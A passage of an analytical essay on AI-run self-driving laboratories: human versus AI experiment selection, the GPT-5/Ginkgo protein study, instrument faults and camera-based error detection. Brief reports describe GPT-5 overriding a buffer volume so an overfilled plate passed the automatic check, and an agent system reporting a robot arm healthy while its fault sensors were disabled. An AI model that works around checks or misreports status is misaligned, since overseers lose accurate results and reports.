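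The experts in the Cornell study had more freedom. For a mixture of bismuth and titanium oxides, the software began with twelve candidate crystal structures and spent 45 rounds looking for good conditions to make each one. The experts then dropped the ones that seemed impossible to make this way. After 25 more rounds they kept only three, and the software spent the last 50 rounds on those. Chang and colleagues infer the benefit from simulations in which aiming at one structure was faster than cycling through all twelve. They did not run the same search without the experts. Their inference is believable, but it assumes the experts drop the right candidates. If they drop a good one by mistake, the software stops aiming for it, much as the droplet optimiser avoided the recipes that had wrongly scored 180°.

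In *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025), scientists intervened only when the search stalled. A robot made polymer films for transistors, with 4,320 possible combinations of settings. Results stopped improving after 12 trials chosen by an optimiser. A software adviser flagged this, compared several prediction models and recommended a different one. The scientists switched models and narrowed the search space, and roughly 20 trials later the best result was about 30% higher. When the system kept the old model, results continued to decline. The changes clearly helped, but the software had detected the stall and recommended the new model, so a simple rule for accepting its advice might have done just as well as the scientists.

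People do worse in a plain optimisation contest. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a comparison of 50 human participants with 50 runs of a Bayesian optimiser. People's yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser overtook them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best possible conditions, which none of the experts found. This suggests that people should help to start a search and then leave it alone. But a contest of this kind has no saturated detectors, so it doesn't test whether people would notice one.

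The Liverpool trial is the most informative comparison, because it used a real laboratory and a difficult problem. The language model chose the first 368 experiments. Starting from those results, a team of chemists and the model each directed 160 more, and the model did so in two separate runs. The researchers then measured the chemists' best recipe and the best recipe from each of the model's runs 15 times. The chemists' recipe averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, and the model's two averaged 117 and 103.

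The gap between 126 and 103 is about five times its standard error, so the chemists' recipe was better than the one that scored 103. The gap between 126 and 117 is slightly under two standard errors and could be luck. The comparison was between one team of chemists and two runs of one model, so another team might have lost. The chemists also tried more varied recipes, which is relevant to the worry that AI narrows research.

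The model also made errors. It treated the whole mass of a platinum salt as platinum. It chose one batch of 16 experiments that was identical to the batch before. It described performance as nearly flat around its best recipe, although halving the amount of one detergent had almost halved the hydrogen produced. Yeow and colleagues blame several of the errors on the model's limited memory and on failures of its data-analysis tool, which better software could fix. The model may also have done worse because it had to choose 16 experiments at a time. In earlier work from the same group, Cissé and colleagues found that language models working alone did best when they chose one at a time.

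Human direction also has drawbacks. In the light-driven chemistry campaigns, people reached a higher yield than the agent, but 27 of their 50 experiments produced nothing, compared with two of the agent's 23. The agent also used 39% as much starting material. Its operator talked to it throughout, however, so it wasn't working alone.

Nearly all of these trials measure who chooses better experiments, but review is mainly supposed to catch mistakes. The evidence on catching mistakes comes from incidents that nobody set out to count, such as the saturated detector.

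### Where the two versions disagree

Under both versions, a chemist would check the Liverpool model's final recipe. The versions differ on what should have happened at batch 29, when the model failed to use its earlier finding about the best dose of platinum. With the shorter illumination, the best recipe used 1.25 ml of platinum solution, but the model went back to the 0.5 ml that had suited the longer illumination. The mistake affected its four remaining batches, or 64 of its 160 experiments.

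Under the strong version, someone should have read the model's summary after batch 29 and stopped the model. Under the limited version, review could wait until the end, and the final claim would have passed because the recipe does make hydrogen at about the rate the model found. Checking claims can catch false ones, but it won't reveal that the laboratory ran 64 experiments searching in the wrong place.

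A defender of the limited version can reasonably reply that when the researchers reran those four batches with a new prompt, the best recipe was the same as before. The rerun had memory failures too, so it doesn't show what a fully corrected model would have found. Still, if experiments are cheap, wasting some may cost less than having a chemist read every summary. The saturated detector is a harder problem for the limited version because it distorted the best recipes' scores, which steer a search.

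Improvements in agents would also affect the two versions differently. If "someone competent" can include an AI system, the strong version is a claim about what today's agents can do, and a better agent with access to the raw traces could make it false. If the term means a person by definition, no experiment could count against the strong version, and it needs an argument that neither Duhem nor Collins supplies. Part of the limited version would hold however good agents became at chemistry, because somebody would still have to decide what the laboratory is for and answer for the harm if an approved reaction went wrong.

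## What people still did when GPT-5 ran a protein laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks released a study in which GPT-5 designed nearly 30,000 chemical mixtures and robots in Boston tested them. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the staff's work in unusual detail, down to who loaded the machines. This detail shows which mistakes the experiments corrected and which ones people corrected.

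The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break bacteria open and keep the contents, called lysate, which include the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, amino acids, an energy source and other reagents. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate from its brightness how much of it a mixture has made.

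GPT-5 had to lower the cost of the ingredients for each gram of protein:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

A recipe can therefore improve by costing less or by making more protein. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) describes the previous record recipe, which came from Michael Jewett's laboratory. That recipe made 2.39 grams of protein per litre, and Smith and colleagues put its full cost at $698 a gram. GPT-5's cheapest recipe made 27% more protein, 3.04 grams per litre, at a 40% lower cost of $422 a gram.

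People chose the goal. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, says in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) that the two companies brainstormed problems together and set the limits of the search before GPT-5 started. They picked a problem where results could be scored quickly and fairly clearly. Some researchers quoted in Nature's *Automated robot scientists spark debate over the future of lab work* doubt that such systems will be much use on problems without a clear measure of progress.

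### Six rounds of experiments

GPT-5 designed whole plates, each with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 recipes in four replicates, filling 312 wells. Three columns held purified green protein at 15 known concentrations so software could convert brightness into grams. Each plate also had positive and negative controls.

Ginkgo's staff wrote a program that checked every design before the robots ran it. The program rejected plates with the wrong layout, too few replicates, unavailable reagents or volumes that the machines could not dispense. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed, because some failed this check. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually left them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow.

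The rounds ran from 0 to 5. GPT-5 designed round 0 with no examples or earlier results to work from.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated several stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Began buying reagents that GPT-5 suggested |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Improved the DNA and the lysate afterwards |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Supplied Jewett's paper, internet access, analysis software and more data |
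| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Nothing major |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning against an expert-written rubric |

The plates in the six rounds add up to 480 and the recipes to 28,008, although the paper gives a total of 29,527 recipes. OpenAI's announcement gives 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, so about a hundred plates fall outside the six rounds.

### Who noticed the problems and who fixed them

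GPT-5 criticised the replicates in the early entries of its laboratory notebook. Identical mixtures on the same plate gave results with a standard deviation of more than 40% of their average. With four replicates, that leaves the average uncertain by more than 20%, so GPT-5 could not have told a good recipe from a slightly better one.

The staff found several problems in the stock solutions that increased the spread between replicates. They diluted three of the stocks so that the dispenser, which moves droplets with sound, could deliver them more accurately. They also changed two ingredients to reduce precipitation, in which a dissolved ingredient turns solid, and tested the new stocks by hand. The typical spread fell to 17%, which reduced the uncertainty of a four-replicate average to about 8.5%.

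The experiments gave a useful correction signal here, and GPT-5 interpreted it correctly. But a few lines of code could have detected the same problem, and the signal did not identify the cause. At that stage GPT-5 received only the amounts of protein, so it could not tell that tyrosine had settled at the bottom of a bottle.

GPT-5 also asked for ingredients that the laboratory did not have. It suggested so many that the staff asked it to rank them, and then bought the ones they could find for sale. Most of the enzymes were unavailable. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly in round 2 and more freely in round 3, and several ended up in the best recipes. So an agent can detect that its search space is too small, but at Ginkgo it needed staff to buy the reagents that enlarged it.

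Before round 3, the staff also gave GPT-5 much more information about each run: the raw brightness, the results of the controls, the batch numbers of the reagents, the dispenser's errors and the real incubation times. When the laboratory was busy, some plates had stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Without the incubation times, GPT-5 might have credited a recipe for extra protein that was due to the longer incubation.

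Smith and colleagues say that human involvement was "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That fairly describes an ordinary day's run, but it leaves out some of the work people did on the project as a whole. The paper credits eight people with preparing and loading materials, another eight with making lysate and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' protocols, because the team had decided not to let GPT-5 write them. OpenAI's list of limitations includes the need for human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling.

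The team tried to automate the choice of which designs to run, because GPT-5 produced more valid designs than the laboratory could test. In rounds 0 to 2, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and criticised each proposal. The team chose designs at random in rounds 3 and 4, and used the rubric in round 5. Some of the best recipes came from designs the AI reviewer had scored highly, and others from designs it had given low scores. Costs kept falling in the two rounds with random choice.

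Smith and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the reviewer helped. The study could hardly have shown this, because the method of choosing plates changed between rounds, as did much else. Choosing half of each round's plates by score and half at random would have been a better test, and it would have added little expense because the laboratory was going to run the plates anyway.

### The two faulty plates

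After the robots had run all 480 plates, the team knew of two with fundamental design flaws.

In one case, GPT-5 tried to add more reagents than would fit. Each well had a limit of 20 microlitres, including 2 of a standard buffer. GPT-5 tried to override the buffer volume to make room, the design passed the automatic check, and the wells received too much liquid. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes what seems to be the same incident slightly differently. In that account, GPT-5 entered a negative volume of water, and Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume. The staff later changed the checking program to reject such designs.

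The other fault was a unit conversion error. GPT-5's code for converting nanolitres to microlitres divided by a million instead of a thousand, so the only reagents it added to any well were glucose and ribose, and the plate made no protein.

An experiment clearly exposes the second kind of mistake. If all 312 wells produce no protein while the controls glow, something is obviously wrong with the design. The overfilled plate is more worrying, because a slightly diluted mixture still makes protein. GPT-5 would have received ordinary-looking numbers for recipes that differed slightly from the ones it had specified, and could have drawn conclusions from them.

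Two in 480 is a low rate, but it counts only the flaws that people found. A mistake that lowered every yield on a plate by a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed. The rate also excludes every design that the checking program rejected, so it measures how well GPT-5 and the program worked together. GPT-5 alone would have done worse.

### How much of the saving came from GPT-5's search?

Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe, which contains 30% lysate and 8.7 nanomolar DNA. The six best recipes from the GPT-5 study all contain 25% lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA. Ginkgo's standard procedure added those amounts to the wells, so GPT-5 was mainly choosing the other ingredients.

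Based on the published figures, a litre of Jewett's mixture costs $1,676, of which $143 is for reagents. A litre of GPT-5's cheapest recipe costs about $1,283, of which about $79 is for reagents. Using less lysate and DNA therefore accounts for roughly $329 of the $393 saved per litre.

The rest of the improvement comes from the higher yield. If the cheaper litre had made only as much protein as Jewett's, the cost would have been about $535 a gram, but the extra protein brings it down to $422. The smaller amounts of lysate and DNA account for between two-fifths and a half of the saving per gram, depending on which changes one counts first.

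GPT-5 may deserve credit for more than the remainder. A mixture with less lysate contains less protein-making machinery, so it should make less protein, but GPT-5's recipes made more. The staff had also improved the lysate, though, so some of the extra protein may have come from that improvement.

Performance improved most in round 3, when GPT-5 gained the internet, a computer, the extra data and Jewett's paper, and the laboratory switched to the better DNA and lysate. Smith and colleagues credit these changes together for the improvement. Rerunning the best recipes from round 2 with the new DNA and lysate would have shown how much those ingredients contributed, and withholding only Jewett's paper from GPT-5 would have shown how much reading it helped. Jewett told Nature that the resulting recipe is "broadly similar" to his own, as Buntz reports, and that it is hard to know how much his laboratory's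 work helped.

Two things suggest that GPT-5 did contribute something. Costs per gram fell in rounds 1 and 2, before it had seen the paper, and again in rounds 4 and 5, when the staff made no comparable change to the ingredients. GPT-5 also proposed replacing an expensive group of ingredients, the nucleoside triphosphates, with cheaper monophosphates before reading that Jewett's recipe did this. Shetty presents this as the model anticipating the improvement. The suggestion was good, but GPT-5 may have remembered it from its training data, since several older recipes that Olsen and colleagues compared with theirs already used monophosphates.

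Another weakness of the comparison with Jewett's recipe is that Smith and colleagues took his yield from his paper. The two yields differ by 0.65 grams per litre, roughly three times the standard error, so chance variation between replicates probably doesn't explain the gap. A difference between the laboratories is much more plausible. Olsen and colleagues began their own study by remaking nine published recipes to compare them fairly. One recipe with a reported yield of 4.0 grams per litre made only 1.0 when they remade it, and another, reported at 0.7, made 1.1.

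27% is small compared with differences like these. Olsen and colleagues found that their recipe held up at three sites, each with its own lysate and reagents, so it may transfer between labs better than most. Even so, Ginkgo could have settled the question with a few wells by mixing Jewett's recipe with its own lysate and testing it next to GPT-5's.

### What the plates measured

GPT-5 learned mostly from reactions in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes. Results in plates and tubes probably differ mainly because of oxygen, which the reactions need. The mixture has about five times as much surface area for its volume in a tube as in a plate.

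The six best recipes turned out like this, in order of cost:

| Cost per gram in tubes | Grams per litre in tubes | Grams per litre in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|
| $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| $425 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
| $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| $446 | 2.92 | 0.49 |
| $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| $470 | 2.75 | 0.53 |

Of the six recipes, the one that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in plates, and the one with the highest yield in plates came fifth in tubes. An agent with only the plate results would have recommended the wrong recipe to anyone planning to use tubes.

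The plate and tube results disagree a little less than the table suggests. The six recipes were selected from thousands, and the pl
tests probably did help to separate them from the very poor ones. The tube yields are also close together, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3, so their exact order is uncertain. But the plate yields of these six recipes vary by a factor of 2.7, and that variation did not predict which would do best in a tube.

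People decided that the plate score did not quite measure what they cared about, so they picked a varied group of promising recipes and tested them in tubes, as a kind of reference measurement. The paper reports that GPT-5 received results from an intermediate format, a plate with 96 larger wells. Software could also schedule such retests, but a person would first have to tell it that the recipe was meant for tubes.

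The staff also tried one of the six recipes on twelve other proteins. Six of the twelve were visible on a gel, the usual test for a useful amount of protein, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Olsen and colleagues made more than 20 proteins with their recipe. GPT-5's score was based only on the green protein, so it could not have learned from six rounds of results that a recipe would fail on another protein.

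With human guidance, GPT-5 also drew general lessons from rounds 3 to 5, including that spermidine, a cheap additive, raises yields. In round 5, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre in mixtures with spermidine and 0.131 in those without. Spermidine may not explain the difference, because GPT-5 chose which mixtures got it and may have added it to recipes that were already better in other ways. The two cheapest recipes contain none. The staff recalculated the medians and called GPT-5's explanations plausible but in need of further tests. A direct test would compare the same recipe with and without spermidine, which the laboratory could do overnight.

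### The cloning study before it

OpenAI had already tried a smaller loop with less human guidance in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). GPT-5 worked on cloning, in which researchers join pieces of DNA and put the result into bacteria. In each round it proposed eight to ten reactions, and scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and returned the best results. Its instructions stayed the same throughout, and people gave no guidance beyond answering its clarifying questions. The final method produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

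The screening rounds measured each reaction only once. When the researchers retested the top eight, many of the gains shrank. They suspect that a few lucky results had carried a whole family of unreliable reactions from one round into the next. One reaction from round 5 held up, making the joining step 2.6 times as efficient. It relies on two added proteins, and the researchers showed that either one alone makes the method worse than the original. People chose the experiments that corrected the screening errors.

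Most of the 79-fold gain came from a different step. GPT-5 proposed 13 ways to get the DNA into the bacteria. The best was to spin the cells down and remove half of the liquid first, which alone gave a 36-fold improvement. This step had only a single round, and GPT-5 made its proposals before seeing any results for it. The test showed which idea worked best, but GPT-5 had no opportunity to learn from the others.

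The study also had a robot repeat one of the improved methods alongside the standard one. The improvement was 2.13-fold with the robot, compared with 2.39-fold when people did the work, but the robot's plates grew only about a tenth as many colonies as theirs. Dividing by the standard method's result cancels a loss that affects both methods equally, so the ratio is a good score for comparing methods. However, an agent that received only the ratio couldn't detect that its robot was handling the cells badly.

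### Newer models in the laboratory

Later in 2026, newer models did more of the design work. In August, Anthropic described a campaign in which Claude designed small proteins to attach to 16 target proteins. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude itself chose which specialist design programs to install and run. Two outside companies then made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results.

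The sixteenth target clumped together, so nobody could tell whether the designs for it worked. Leaving it out was right. A program that counted those designs as failures would have repeated the mistake in the droplet campaign, where failed photographs were recorded as angles of 180°.

The outside tests are good evidence for the designs because Anthropic did not do the measuring. But they came after Claude had finished designing, so they can't show whether it would have learned from its failures. The same seems true of OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November. Those models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets.

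Skill at reading messy laboratory data would have helped more at Ginkgo than better design, which does not keep a stock solution dissolved. OpenAI now tests that skill as well. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduces 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI says the models still fall short in places.

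It is also unclear how much of the Ginkgo result came from good judgement and how much from the number of experiments. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive Jason Kelly, attributes the result to experiments running 24 hours a day and says the model was not smarter than scientists. Jewett's group tested 1,231 recipes in about 175 hours of laboratory work. GPT-5 had roughly 24 times as many recipes to learn from, and it already had Jewett's answer when it started round 3.

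Jewett asked what would happen if people had the robots too. 张 reports in *AI杀入科学家“主场* that Ginkgo planned a contest to find out. Jewett was originally going to compete alone against a team of OpenAI's agents. In September, Ginkgo opened the contest to any scientist, partly to avoid adding to scientists' anxiety about AI. The new version was due to run from mid-October until about the end of the year.

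Both sides submit recipes for three proteins. They receive the same list of chemicals and may add up to ten more. Ginkgo's robots make every recipe, so neither side has the advantage of robots, which makes this a much better test than comparing GPT-5 with a published number. The first round uses the green protein again, and the cheapest recipe wins. The later rounds use harder proteins and also consider whether each one has folded correctly, because misfolded protein is useless to a drug company.

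## Can a laboratory notice that its own instruments are wrong?

A low score can mean that a recipe is bad, but it can also mean that the detector misread a good recipe or that the robot never made it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, argue that an autonomous laboratory has to keep at least three outcomes apart:

- a valid negative result, in which the laboratory ran and measured the experiment properly and the recipe did badly
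- an invalid measurement, in which the reading or its interpretation is wrong
- a failed operation, such as a blocked line, in which the planned experiment never took place

Only a valid negative result is evidence against the recipe, but an optimiser that receives only a score can't distinguish which of the three occurred. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the score can't show what to repair, since it falls both when the software picks a poor experiment and when the robot carries out a good one badly.

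Suppose a thick mixture yields 80% and a thin one yields 60%, but the thick mixture clogs the dispenser in four runs out of ten. If the laboratory records each clogged run as a yield of zero, the thick mixture averages 48% and the optimiser ranks it below the thin one, when the laboratory actually needs a wider nozzle. Replicates make the error worse, because the average settles on 48% and the optimiser's uncertainty shrinks.

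Treating the clogged runs as missing data, as the agent proposed in the droplet campaign, corrects the average, but the optimiser will then keep choosing a mixture that fails four times in ten. Chen and colleagues recommend logging each failure with its cause, so that the software also learns which experiments the equipment can carry out. For the thick mixture, it would then separately estimate the yield of a successful run (80%) and the chance that a run succeeds (60%).

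An agent can also make the opposite mistake and blame the equipment for every disappointing result. Wang, Deng and colleagues warn that this throws away real information. Blaming the equipment can also inflate the scores. If yields vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and an agent runs each recipe twice and keeps the better reading, its reported yields will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

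The agent should be more suspicious of a bad result among its best recipes than of one early in a campaign. Suppose 5% of runs fail and return zero. Early on, when perhaps a fifth of the recipes really yield nothing, faults cause about 21% of the zeros. Among the best recipes, where perhaps 1% really yield nothing, they cause 84%. A false zero also does more damage among the best recipes, like the false 180° readings in the droplet campaign.

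### Common faults and the checks that catch them

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) distinguishes explicit failures, in which a device reports an error or stops responding, from implicit ones, in which it keeps working but its results are no longer valid. A lapsed calibration can spoil many runs before anyone notices because, unlike a jammed arm, it doesn't block the next run.

Chen and colleagues name clogged dispensers, instrument drift, ageing reagents and changes in the room among the things that make these laboratories unreliable. Most common faults have a fairly cheap check:

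| Fault | What the results look like | A check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Clogged dispenser | Low or erratic scores, especially for thick mixtures | Weigh the container before and after dispensing |
| Drift | Scores slowly rise or fall, whatever the recipe | Run the same control at intervals |
| Ageing reagent | Scores decline, then jump when somebody opens a new bottle | Run one recipe from the old and new bottles side by side |
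| Misplaced sample | An ordinary score under the wrong recipe's name | Scan a barcode and photograph the position |
| Residue from the last sample | Scores resemble the previous sample's | Measure a blank after a strong sample |
| Changes in the room | Scores vary with the time of day or the season | Log temperature and humidity, and spread replicates over several days |

Each check misses some errors. Weighing shows how much liquid went in but not whether it was the right liquid. If a control is made from an ageing bottle of reagent, its readings will decline along with those of the samples, so it can't show whether the reagent is failing or the instrument is drifting. Replicates reveal a dispenser that delivers erratic volumes, as they did in the GPT-5 protein study, but not one that always delivers 10% too little.

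Controls can also be slow to reveal a small error. Suppose a control's readings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the laboratory raises an alarm only when a reading is more than 9 points off. About one check in 370 will then give a false alarm. But if the instrument starts reading 3 points too high, the laboratory will need 44 checks on average to notice. If the laboratory averages four replicates of the control at each check, it can tighten the limit to 4.5 points with no more false alarms, and it will notice the error after about six checks. It then uses roughly 25 control samples instead of 44, and the error spoils far fewer experiments before it is found.

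Sometimes the laboratory needs a different sensor more than it needs better software. The Chemputer, a robot that carries out chemical syntheses, has to find the boundary between two layers of liquid. Optical sensing failed on some coloured or cloudy mixtures, according to Wang, Deng and colleagues, so the robot's engineers measured electrical conductivity instead, a change the Chemputer could not have made to itself.

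### Why the best result is usually too high

Even a laboratory with no faults will tend to overrate its best result. In the earlier example of twenty equally good recipes, luck alone produced the winner. In a real search the recipes differ in quality, so the winner is usually both good and lucky.

Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 candidates once each. Their true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the random error in each measurement also has a standard deviation of 1.

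1. The measured values vary for both reasons, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's measured value is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.
3. Real differences account for half of the variance in the measurements, so on average half of the winner's lead is real. Its true value is about 2.3.

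The best candidate in the set has a true value of about 3.24, so the laboratory has usually also passed over a better candidate than the one it chose.

Averaging four replicates of each candidate reduces the standard deviation of the random error from 1 to 0.5. The averages have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, and real differences between candidates account for 80% of their variance.

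| How the laboratory measures | Winner's measured value | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| Once each | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Four replicates, independent errors | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Four replicates, same error every time | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Measuring all 1,000 candidates four times takes 4,000 measurements, but most of them go to candidates with no chance of winning. If the laboratory measures each candidate once and then retests the top 100 three times each, it needs 1,300 measurements and picks the same winner about 97% of the time. An agent can follow this rule without a reviewer.

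The last row of the table is the harder case, in which a hypothetical camera misreads each foaming mixture by a different amount but repeats the same error for that mixture each time. Four hundred replicates would leave the figures at 4.6 and 2.3. A water control won't help either, so the laboratory needs a control that foams or a second measurement method that foam doesn't affect.

An error that is the same for every candidate does less harm to the search. If the instrument adds 2 to every reading, the ranking doesn't change, so the laboratory chooses the same winner. But it will report a value of 6.6 for a candidate whose true value is 2.3, and it can correct that claim only with a control or a second method.

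### When the robots jam at night

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which mixes and bakes powders to make new materials, runs overnight with nobody in the room. According to Scientific American, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a lack of ingredients stops the work, and the robots can't always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

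A jam that stops the laboratory wastes some hours, but it doesn't give the optimiser a false score. When the A-Lab's software misidentifies a material, however, nothing jams, so no one gets a message.

Other laboratories have tried to reduce the number of calls for help. Möller and colleagues built software that restarts a campaign automatically after most faults, because a sensor that timed out or a device that disconnected will often work the next time. The software doesn't restart after a fault that is bound to recur, such as an impossible recipe, and it waits for a person if the same fault happens twice in a row. It identifies a repeat by the type of error and the device involved, and ignores the rest of the error message because volumes and timestamps differ every time.

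In August 2026, Anthropic opened a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory equipment. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, used it to recover from a missing rack of tubes. When a robot arm reached for the rack and found nothing, the software invoked Claude, which confirmed through the cameras that the rack was missing. The rack turned up in the centrifuge, the arm retrieved it, and the run continued without human help. Automata attributes about 80% of its robot-arm errors to misplaced plates and racks, so this kind of recovery could spare staff many night-time call-outs. However, Automata described only one demonstration and gave no success rate.

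QuEra, which builds quantum computers, measured how often a script could recover its lasers, which have to hold an extremely precise frequency and sometimes lose it. QuEra's original script could handle only the failures its programmers had anticipated. Claude spent a night rewriting it and testing each version on the real laser. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, which summarises reports from the first users, the old script worked 58% of the time and the new one restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), with no agent involved in the final test.

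Lasers suit this approach unusually well because an instrument can measure within seconds whether the frequency is right, so every attempted repair has a clear result. The trials also used disturbances the team had created on purpose. When something physically broke, Claude could not diagnose it.

Claude had similar trouble at the drug company Genentech, where it was adjusting how quickly a robot draws up liquids. Protein solutions form bubbles, which distort the volume and interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface. The fault was visible because the sensor reported errors, but Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Anthropic says that researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the failure was physical and not a software bug. After they explained this, Claude moved to clean wells and mixed less for the rest of the run,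 and the lesson was added to a set of reusable instructions.

People had to make the diagnosis, but only once, because the next agent can read the instructions. A camera might also have helped. At Tetsuwan Scientific, noze reports, a camera detected bubbles in a tube, and the system proposed spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge.

An agent at Carnegie Mellon University rejected a bad measurement on its own while testing how a response changes with dose. The readings saturated at the highest concentrations, so the data fitted the expected curve poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and repeated the experiment. Unlike the model in the Liverpool catalysis trial, which missed a saturated detector, the agent could judge its readings against a whole curve.

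### Can cameras catch a robot's mistakes?

Most laboratory robots carry on without checking that each movement has worked, whereas a person who puts a vial in the wrong place usually notices and moves it. Several groups are therefore training AI models to watch for such errors.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, built a large collection of examples for them to learn from. Real accidents in a chemistry laboratory are dangerous and expensive to stage, so the team used a simulator. It shifts the robot's movements slightly, changes the friction or the thickness of a liquid, or swaps the order of the steps. The collection has more than 20,000 recorded attempts at over 70 tasks, some successful and some not. The failures fall into 11 types:

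- protocol violation and improper handling
- steps in the wrong order and missing steps
- wrong position or angle of the arm, and movements that stop early
- gripper faults and objects that slip
- three kinds of misjudged position: of the target, of the operation and of the grasp

The team trained a model on these examples and asked it whether each attempt contained an error. It was right 90.8% of the time in familiar settings and 71.0% when both the scene and the objects were new. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 52.3% in the familiar settings, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. Newer general models may do better.

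The team then had the trained model correct the movements of two robot controllers as they worked in the simulator. Success rates rose in all eight tests, by 4 to 16 percentage points. Each test had only 25 trials, so these gains represent one to four extra successes per test. Across all eight tests, successes rose from 82 to 100 out of 200. That increase is slightly less than two standard errors, but improvement in all eight tests would rarely happen by luck. Even with the model's corrections, the robots succeeded only half the time, with rates ranging from 20% at closing an oven door to 84% at picking something up.

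All 11 types are handling mistakes, which a camera has some chance of seeing, and none involves a drifting detector or an old reagent. A perfect supervisor of this kind would greatly reduce failed operations but miss most invalid measurements.

In *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025) put a camera on the arm of a real mobile robot in Liverpool. Their model checks whether the robot has placed a rack properly. If it hasn't, the model identifies which way the rack is off and whether the robot can recover. The model inspected racks correctly 97.9% of the time. As Wang, Deng and colleagues point out, this figure measures how well the model recognised errors that people had staged, not how often the robot repaired them.

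In a separate test, the Liverpool robot moved racks and vials 600 times over eight hours without a failure. When failures are rare, even an accurate inspector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one placement in 200 fails, and the inspector misjudges 2.1% of both good and bad placements. In 10,000 placements, it would catch 49 of the 50 failures and raise about 209 false alarms. About four in five alarms would be false, and a student woken by them would soon start ignoring them.

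A second check can reduce false alarms. *BioMARS* (2025) describes a robot for biology experiments that checks its work in two stages. A fast model compares each step with stored images, and a slower model that also processes language examines anything unusual. This reduced the share of good steps wrongly flagged from 8.7% to 1.4%.

MIT's CRESt system tested fuel-cell catalysts for three months, exploring more than 900 chemistries in 3,500 electrochemical tests. MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments* reports that poor reproducibility was a major problem early on, because small differences in mixing and processing changed the results. The team gave vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, access to cameras and to knowledge from the scientific literature. The models could detect a sample whose shape was off by a millimetre,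 or a pipette that had moved something out of place. They then suggested causes and remedies to the researchers by text and voice.

The researchers adopted some of the suggestions, and the results became more consistent. People still did most of the debugging. Unlike a pass-or-fail inspector, the models proposed reasons why two supposedly identical samples differed, which seems to have been useful. But there was no comparison period with the cameras off, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the models caused.

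### How many faults go unnoticed?

The CRESt account gives no figure for faults the cameras missed, and none of the other studies gives one for a working laboratory. LabRobFail's 90.8% is an overall accuracy, so it doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms.

It is hard to judge how good an alarm is from how rarely it goes off. *Octopus Protocol* (2026) describes an AI agent that controlled a robot arm for two hours and 36 minutes. When the elbow motor showed signs of heat, the agent responded well by writing limits on how hard and how long the motor could work. But for the last 87 minutes, the system reported that the arm was healthy because every joint that could report a fault was disabled. A camera was pointed at the arm throughout, but the system never used it to check the report. Software that counted a silent sensor as "unknown" instead of "healthy" would have avoided this error.

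Planting faults is the most direct way to measure how many a laboratory misses. The Carnegie Mellon team tried six on its real equipment: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The software blocked all six before anything moved. That is a good start, but a system that misses 39% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of blocking all six. Software could also check for all of these faults before a run began. A harder test would replace a reagent with a diluted one, or dim a lamp by 5%, and count how many experiments the agent runs before it flags the problem.

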